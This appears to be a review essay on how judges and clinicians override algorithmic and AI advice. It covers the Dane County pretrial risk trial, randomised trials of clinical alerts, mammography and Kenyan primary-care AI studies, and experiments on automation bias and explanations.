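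Because random assignment makes the two halves alike, the first comparison can subtract one half's counts from the other's. The raw counts for new arrests come from Imai and colleagues' earlier version of the data. The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each half:

| | Signature bonds followed by a new arrest | Signature bonds with no new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Without the advice (943 cases) | 211 (22.4%) | 494 (52.4%) |
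| With the advice (948 cases) | 202 (21.3%) | 503 (53.1%) |

When judges received the advice, bad releases fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share of people who correctly got a signature bond rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points (the figures above add up to 1.8 because of rounding).

This improvement could easily be due to chance, since its rough 95% range runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant change using updated data and adjusting for recorded facts about each person.

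The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the PSA improved accuracy. If the advice changed about 6 decisions in 100, it could have removed at most about 6 errors in 100. A range of 7 points either way is too wide to distinguish excellent advice from useless advice. The finding that the PSA did not improve accuracy fairly describes the interim data, but it does not rule out an improvement.

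The same problem affects the researchers' test of whether the commissioner overrode the right recommendations. They separated people for whom the tool recommended cash bail from people for whom it recommended a signature bond, then compared the two halves of the trial within each group to remove the baseline disagreement. If he had filtered the advice well, he would have followed cash bail recommendations more often for people who would have misbehaved than for people who would not, and the reverse for signature bonds. They found no significant sign of this in either group. But the advice changed only about 28 decisions among people recommended for cash bail, so this is weak evidence that his overrides were poor.

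All these comparisons assume that the advice affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision, an assumption that looks doubtful in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision in front of the defendant, and that an assessor often brought it up if he forgot. Defendants may therefore have learned that they had been rated risky. This probably made little difference, because outcomes in the two halves were so similar.

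### The tool on its own

The comparison between the commissioner and the tool alone depends on the cases where they disagreed. In the half without advice, the tool would have set cash bail for 195 people to whom the commissioner gave signature bonds, and the records show how those people behaved. The tool would also have given signature bonds to 89 people for whom he set cash bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

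Even so, the tool would almost certainly have produced more needless cash bail. The assumption most favourable to the tool is that all 89 of those cash bails were needless, so that it would have avoided 89. To break even, it could then have added at most 89 needless cash bails among the 195, so at least 106 of the 195 (54%) would have had to be arrested again. Among everyone who got a signature bond in that half, 30% were arrested again.

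Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more careful method. The tool was harsher than the commissioner and gave more false alarms, especially for non-white defendants, but the two did not clearly differ in bad releases.

Whether the commissioner or the tool did better overall depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the commissioner did clearly better, for new arrests, if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a bad release. Below that ratio, the data do not show which did better, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. A ratio of 1.78 is a demanding standard, equivalent to setting cash bail only for people whose risk of a new arrest is above 64%. This part of the trial therefore does not settle the question for someone who thinks a bad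 release is the worse error, as many officials do.

The result is stronger for violent crime. In the 2024 version of the paper, the commissioner does clearly better than the tool at ratios of 0.35 and above. A ratio of 0.35 corresponds to setting cash bail when the risk is above 26%. Only about 5% of people had a new violent arrest, so by this measure nearly all of the tool's extra cash bails would have been needless.

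The tool produced more false alarms than the commissioner largely because of the county's cutoff, which led the tool to recommend cash bail for 36% of people, while the commissioner set it for 25%. A more lenient cutoff would have produced fewer false alarms.

The measure also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if that person would misbehave on cash bail too. If the 5% estimate is right, most of the cash bails counted as correct went to people who would misbehave either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results compare how well each decision-maker predicted misbehaviour, but don't measure how much good the decisions did.

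The researchers also looked for the cases in which the commissioner should see the PSA's advice. The best rule they found was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing the advice, this rule would have reduced his errors on new arrests by about 1 percentage point, so even well-targeted advice would have helped him little.

#### A language model as the judge

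Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's 12 inputs for each person, and asked it to decide on bail and explain its decision. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the commissioner and recommended more needless cash bail, in every group defined by race or sex.

The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would do. Some of the difficulty also came from the prompt and the limited information. The prompt called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" but gave no threshold, so the model's harshness may largely reflect the threshold it happened to use. The model also had none of the information in the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments. A better model with the same 12 facts might use a more sensible threshold,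 but the facts would still limit how well it could predict.

### Why the tool beat most judges elsewhere

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool when they overrode it. In Dane County, the commissioner seems to have done at least as well as the tool, which doesn't necessarily contradict their finding.

The most important difference between the two studies is how they measured error. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cutoff until it released as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues left the cutoff where the county had set it. Suppose a commissioner gives signature bonds to 750 of 1,000 people, and 150 of them have a new arrest. The tool, with a stricter cutoff, would give signature bonds to 640 people, of whom 115 would have a new arrest. It would release 35 fewer people who have a new arrest, but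 it would set cash bail for 110 more people, 75 of whom would not have had one. If the two errors count equally, the tool makes 40 more errors than the commissioner.

Now suppose the county relaxes the cutoff until the tool also gives 750 signature bonds, and 142 of those people have a new arrest. The tool now has 8 fewer arrests than the commissioner for the same number of releases, so the same formula does worse than the commissioner in the first comparison and better in the second. The Dane County analysis does not show how the PSA would have done in the second kind of comparison, but its weak link with behaviour there suggests that any advantage would have been small.

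The mid-Atlantic city had also adapted its tool to local defendants, which Dane County had not done with the PSA. Angelova and colleagues recorded whether defendants got out of jail, while the Dane County analysis recorded whether the commissioner set cash bail, which defendants could pay to be released.

Hearing from lawyers may also have helped the Dane County commissioner spot exceptions that the mid-Atlantic judges, who worked from a written report, would have missed. The trial did not test this.

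The mid-Atlantic study covered 62 judges, about a tenth of whom beat their tool, while the Dane County trial covered mainly one commissioner. If commissioners vary as much as those judges, Dane County's may be one of the better ones, and a trial in another county could have the opposite result.

The Dane County comparison needs fewer assumptions. It uses random assignment and gives a range of answers where outcomes are missing, whereas the mid-Atlantic estimate depends on extrapolating to a point where judges release everyone. But it leaves some questions open, including which of the two made fewer errors in total on new arrests.

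### Trials in other counties

The lab is running randomised trials of the PSA elsewhere, and Danser and colleagues planned to use them to check whether weak prediction and a lack of deterrence explain the results. Polk and Linn counties in Iowa adopted the PSA in 2018, and the plan there was similar to Dane County's, with two years of randomised hearings and two years of follow-up. Trials in several counties would help to separate the PSA's effect from one commissioner's habits. They would be most informative where the advice changes many more than 6 decisions in 100, because only there could good or bad advice visibly affect what defendants do.

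## Trials and field studies of alerts and AI advice in clinical care

Hospital software can easily hide an alert for a random half of patients, much as clerks in Dane County held back a printout, and researchers have used this to run trials of computer advice in live care. Unlike the chart reviews of overridden drug alerts, these trials can show whether the advice helped patients, but they are worse at showing whether clinicians were right to ignore it. In one trial, an alert that was hard to override delayed treatment that patients needed. In another, clinicians often rejected or only partly followed advice that experts thought sound. In most of the other studies, it is not yet clear how well clinicians separated good advice from bad.

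### Kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter the blood. It often causes no symptoms, so doctors can miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of an alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and randomised 6,030 patients. For about half of them, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the record. Prescribers who clicked to agree or disagree with the diagnosis did not see the alert again for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software logged the alert without showing it.

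The pop-up alert changed care slightly. Doctors ordered an intravenous drip for 38% of the patients with alerts and 35% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%, respectively. In both groups, 24% of patients saw a kidney specialist. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury.

This result is weak evidence of how well doctors filter advice. The alert was nearly always correct but recommended almost nothing, so a doctor could agree with it every time and still have no proven treatment to give.

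The results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 deaths). Wilson and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain the difference, partly because the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals before the trial. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the two non-teaching hospitals may have differed from the other four in many other ways.

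Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group, so the death rate at the four teaching hospitals must have been slightly lower with the alert, at about 7.9% against 9.0% without it. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers tested whether extra fluids, changes in drugs or the number of other alerts explained the excess deaths at the two smaller hospitals, and none did. The alert may have harmed patients there, but this evidence does not prove it.

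*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that recommended an action. It enrolled 5,060 patients who had acute kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys. Doctors stopped such a drug within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Most of the apparent compliance would therefore have happened without the alerts, which changed about 5 decisions in 100. Death, dialysis or worse kidney injury followed in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

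The effect on prescribing varied with the drug:

| Drug | Stopped without alert | Stopped with alert | What guidelines advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 79% | 82% | Stop |
| Certain blood pressure drugs | 62% | 71% | Consider stopping |
| Acid-reducing drugs | 17% | 22% | No advice |

The alert made the least difference where the guidelines were clearest, because most doctors were already following them. It changed more decisions about the blood pressure drugs, where experts disagree about whether stopping helps, but patients taking those drugs did no better with the alert.

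Among patients taking acid-reducing drugs, 27% of those with alerts had a bad outcome, compared with 31% of those without. But the alerts led only about 5 more patients in 100 to stop the drug. To explain the difference, stopping would have had to prevent a bad outcome in four of those five, which is hard to believe. The researchers' analysis attributed only about a tenth of the benefit to stopping the drug. The rest may have come from other changes in care or from luck.

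Later research on kidney alerts has been only slightly more favourable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, randomised 2,208 hospital patients to usual care or to an alert with a bundle of recommended care. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury in the alert group, but those patients did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts.

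### An alert that was hard to override

To keep doctors from ignoring an alert, designers can make it block the order. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007, using an alert for the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause bleeding when taken together. According to Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, clinicians in the intervention group saw a pop-up stating that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians to warn them, as was normal practice at the hospitals.

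The trial randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, but only 100 of them ordered the two drugs together. After 57% of blocking alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where the software logged the alert but did not show it. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though it had not disappeared by the end.

The alert also stopped some orders that should have gone through. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it to prevent infection. Two others had to wait for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

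These four were among the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. The researchers did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether it did more good than harm. Ten minutes is also a short time, and some of the patients may have received both drugs later. The trial does show a drawback of making overrides difficult, which is that a block discourages correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

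A 2025 review of 69 studies, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that almost all alerts improved prescribing and that most of the studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. It also described another case in which clinicians mostly followed an alert but patients did worse. Surgical wound infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

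### Sepsis alerts and the doctors who answer them

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to give antibiotics within hours. TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, estimates from the patient's record whether sepsis is developing and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss the alert. A study at five hospitals included 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that their death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

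Nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, so the link between prompt confirmation and lower mortality could appear even if the alert did nothing. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, with a fever and a clear infection, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have puzzling symptoms, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the puzzling ones. Of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 160 die (13.3%). Of the other 800, 140 die (17.5%). Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, even though the alert has not changed any patient's outcome.

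Very sick patients can produce the same pattern. If a dying patient has refused intensive treatment, the doctor has little reason to answer the alert, and the death makes slow confirmation look more harmful than it is. If doctors respond fastest to patients who are close to collapse, however, the comparison will understate the benefit of responding quickly. Statistical adjustment can account only for what the record contains, and it is difficult to record how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside.

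Some sepsis models may make this problem worse by sending alerts mainly about patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of health records. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures when they suspect infection, so a doctor who promptly confirms an alert sent after the order may only be agreeing with their own earlier judgment.

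An outside test of Epic's widely used commercial sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught only a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts. The similarity of the two percentages doesn't show that staff picked out the correct alerts, because acknowledging alerts at random could have produced the same figure.

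*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies examined what happened in practice as well as the accuracy of the predictions. One was a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alert speeded up treatment, because the comparison does not depend on which doctors chose to respond.

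### Prompts that question a mammogram reading

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support for each mammogram.

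The radiologist first read the mammogram in the viewer without a warning. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the software rated the images highly suspicious, the viewer marked the region and displayed a prompt to reconsider. The record therefore includes the radiologist's own reading from before the prompt.

The prompt appeared 2,233 times among the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI support. Radiologists dismissed it 1,156 times (52%) and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some.

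The radiologists do not seem to have been clicking the prompts away. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with a suspicious rating, compared with 30 seconds on those the software did not classify either way. Whether they dismissed the right prompts depends on how many of the 1,156 women had cancer, which the study did not yet know:

| Cancers among the dismissed prompts | Correct prompts dismissed | False prompts dismissed | Selectivity |
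|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57% | 57 points |
| 50 | 20% | 56% | 36 points |
| 219 | 52% | 52% | 0 points |

If the radiologists had dismissed prompts at random, the dismissed prompts would have included about 219 cancers. The planned follow-up, two to three years after screening, should help fill in the first column, since many missed cancers appear between screenings or at the next one.

Dismissing a correct AI prompt may sometimes have done the woman no harm. AI support was associated with about one extra cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that stays within the milk ducts and may never spread. Invasive cancer was diagnosed in 5.2 per 1,000 women with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

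The software also tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of those in the AI group to a conference anyway, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 2.7 recalls after accepted prompts. Some of these decisions were not overrides, because only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for more than half of the women in the AI group. When the researchers simulated a programme in which the normal tag was final, recalls were 15% lower and cancer detection about 17% higher than without AI. Whether finding the 20 cancers justifies recalling almost 1,900 women without cancer is a question about values, like the choice of a bail cutoff.

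PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and their results held up in several checks. Some of them work for the company that makes the AI software. The PRAIM paper cites MASAI, a randomised trial that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers, and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

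### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. In early 2025 the company gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, software that sends the patient's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as the clinician types. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red response appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

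Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see how often their visits would have ended with a red response. At first the two groups hardly differed, with 35% to 40% of visits in each ending with an unresolved red response. This suggests that clinicians with access were missing or ignoring many of the warnings.

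Penda then sent each clinician their own rate and how it ranked among colleagues, and had experienced users coach the others. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the rest. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

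A low rate of unresolved red responses is not always good. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended in green. The warnings were informative, but the physicians found no error in about a third of the visits that ended in red, so those clinicians may have been right not to change course. One clinician complained of getting red for prescribing injections to a patient who, according to the notes, was vomiting everything. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, which would be ideal only if the software were never wrong. Clinicians could also clear some warnings by writing fuller notes without changing the treatment.

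#### The randomised follow-up

A randomised trial followed at 16 clinics from April to July 2025, without extra incentives to use the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

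The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while another had 310 and 723. If treatments are more likely to fail for patients at some clinics, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The researchers' adjusted range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

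An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses:

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow | 232 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | |

The panel judged 716 (72%) of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. It did not endorse 82 of the alerts, so at least 150 of the 232 alerts that clinicians rejected gave sound advice. Rejections account for at most 232 of the unjustified decisions. In the other 484 or more, the clinician had followed the advice fully or in part. Partial compliance was therefore a bigger problem than outright rejection, and a count of overrides would miss it.

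The panel worked from charts, so it may have missed unrecorded reasons, such as what the patient could afford, but these would have to be very common to explain most of the 716 decisions. Clinicians in this trial probably filtered out some good advice, though the trial could not show how much that affected patients' health.

A 2026 press release from NIHR Birmingham BRC is titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from 2,000 records, in which reviewers more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes, and better notes can make the same decision look more reasonable. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly.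 Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

Measuring treatment failure at fourteen days may also miss some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Finding such a defect may matter greatly to one child but barely change the average result across thousands of patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital stays.

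Two deaths in the earlier study show why both the tool and the clinician's response to it matter. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the software, running silently, had logged several red warnings. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings, which did not yet appear reliably. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the advice itself caused harm. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make clinicians more likely to follow it.

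### When doctors depart from guidelines

Many clinical guidelines resemble the PSA. A doctor adds up points, and the total determines the recommendation. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, one widely used score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. For patients with high scores, guidelines generally recommend a blood thinner, which prevents strokes but can cause bleeding.

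Jason Abaluck, Leila Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined whether doctors had good reasons to depart from this advice. They combined patient records from the US veterans' health system with data from randomised trials of blood thinners. The trials provide an estimate of how much different kinds of patient benefit from treatment, which the sepsis and mammography studies lack. If doctors had good reasons to depart from the guideline, they would have withheld the drug mostly from patients who stood to gain less. The researchers found that measurable differences in benefit did not justify most departures, and estimated that strict adherence would prevent about a quarter more strokes.

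A doctor may know things that could not be measured, such as that a patient often falls or refuses the regular blood tests that warfarin requires. But such reasons would have to be common, and closely related to which patients go untreated, to justify most of the departures.

In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), Amy Finkelstein, Petra Persson and colleagues used Swedish records to compare how often patients followed 63 guidelines about medicines. They compared doctors and their close relatives with other patients with similar recorded characteristics. Patients without a doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, and doctors and their relatives did so about 4 percentage points less often. Ignorance and poor communication should be rarer in doctors' families, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

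Doctors may know when a guideline does not fit a particular person, and they have strong reason to get the decision right for themselves and their families. But they may also be overconfident. Robyn Dawes and colleagues warned that clinicians find too many exceptions to a formula, and this could also apply to a doctor's own prescriptions. The Swedish adherence rates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they show who departed from the guidelines, not whether doing so made them healthier.

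## Whether people catch wrong advice in experiments

Records of doctors who depart from guidelines seldom show whether the guideline was wrong for the patient. In an experiment, researchers can put errors in the advice, so they know which advice people should reject. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate in most of these experiments, and explaining the advice did little to prevent this. When a software fault gave workers at a child-protection hotline wrong scores, they did better than the clinicians, probably because they could check the facts elsewhere.

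### The same cases with and without errors

In the basic design, comparable people judge the same cases with no advice, correct advice or incorrect advice. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by *G* percentage points and incorrect advice lowers it by *L*. Advice improves overall accuracy only if the tool is right in more than *L*/(*G* + *L*) of cases. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 15, the tool has to be right more than 75% of the time.

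Many experiments have no comparison group that works without advice, perhaps because experts' time is expensive. Researchers may then find that people do, say, 20 points better with right advice than with wrong advice, but they can't tell how much of that gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a normal AI model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About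 half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed that figure as follows:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

By the formula above, these predictions would help overall only if the normal model supplied at least 80% of them, or 67% if they came with explanations. The 67% figure is uncertain because the 2.3-point benefit of explaining the biased predictions could easily be due to chance (the 95% range is −2.7 to 7.2). The clinicians were still right about 62% of the time with the biased model, so they did not copy it blindly. But they lost far more accuracy from its predictions than they gained from the normal model's.

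The study ended in January 2023. Models have become much more accurate since then, but that doesn't necessarily make people better at noticing the errors that remain.

### Mammogram readers and experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings that helps determine next steps in care. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

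| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

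The study had no group without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The readers may also have learned to trust it after ten correct suggestions in a row. In the German screening study, by contrast, radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the AI's prompt, and they dismissed about half of the prompts.

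*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Hospitals therefore face a difficult choice, because the staff who benefit most from AI advice are also the most likely to accept it when it is wrong.

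### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied an AI's own errors. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same X-rays in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so they would forget the earlier readings. The average opinion of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

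The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their estimates about 18% closer to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. They also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure without the AI and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

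Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

A radiologist who reasons perfectly gives full weight to her own assessment (*d* = 1) and to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1), counting only the part of that evidence that is new to her. The radiologists in the study had a *d* close to 1 and a *b* below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

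Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.9. Suppose also that a radiologist has examined a faint shadow on the patient's scan and put the chance at 5%. Applying the full multiplier would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 17%, and applying it with *b* = 0.5 would raise it to 9%. But if the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, the estimate should hardly change.

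Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist do worse than with no AI, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting therefore causes most of the harm. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these mistakes.

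The same experiment also supports human discretion. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, made the radiologists more accurate. Their unaided estimates also contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked, but they combined it badly with that prediction. The AI came from research published in 2019, and a better one would leave radiologists less to add.

### Whether explanations help

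An explanation might help people reject bad advice by exposing faulty reasoning, or it might make bad advice more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

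Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 12 percentage points over working alone. The other two formats raised it by 5 and 2.5 points, but these gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25% to 31% of those that came with little or no explanation. The benefit probably came from something else, such as radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), although the step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers controlled for this.

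The ranked list did worst, even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Some of them may have made the same mistake independently, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format.

Explanations also have no effect if nobody reads them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 42 UK clinicians were asked whether patients in 12 written cases could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. When AI explanations were available, they opened them only 9% of the time.

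These clinicians nevertheless identified and ignored incorrect advice. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade-press account, adds that they also had a familiar national checklist for the decision, which may have made errors easier to spot. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because only about 21 clinicians saw each case with the AI's advice, so the study could have missed a moderate pull towards wrong answers. Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although it made participants as a whole less likely to switch patients to oral drugs.

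### Doctors and language models that err

A 2024 trial showed that doctors can also fail to use good advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

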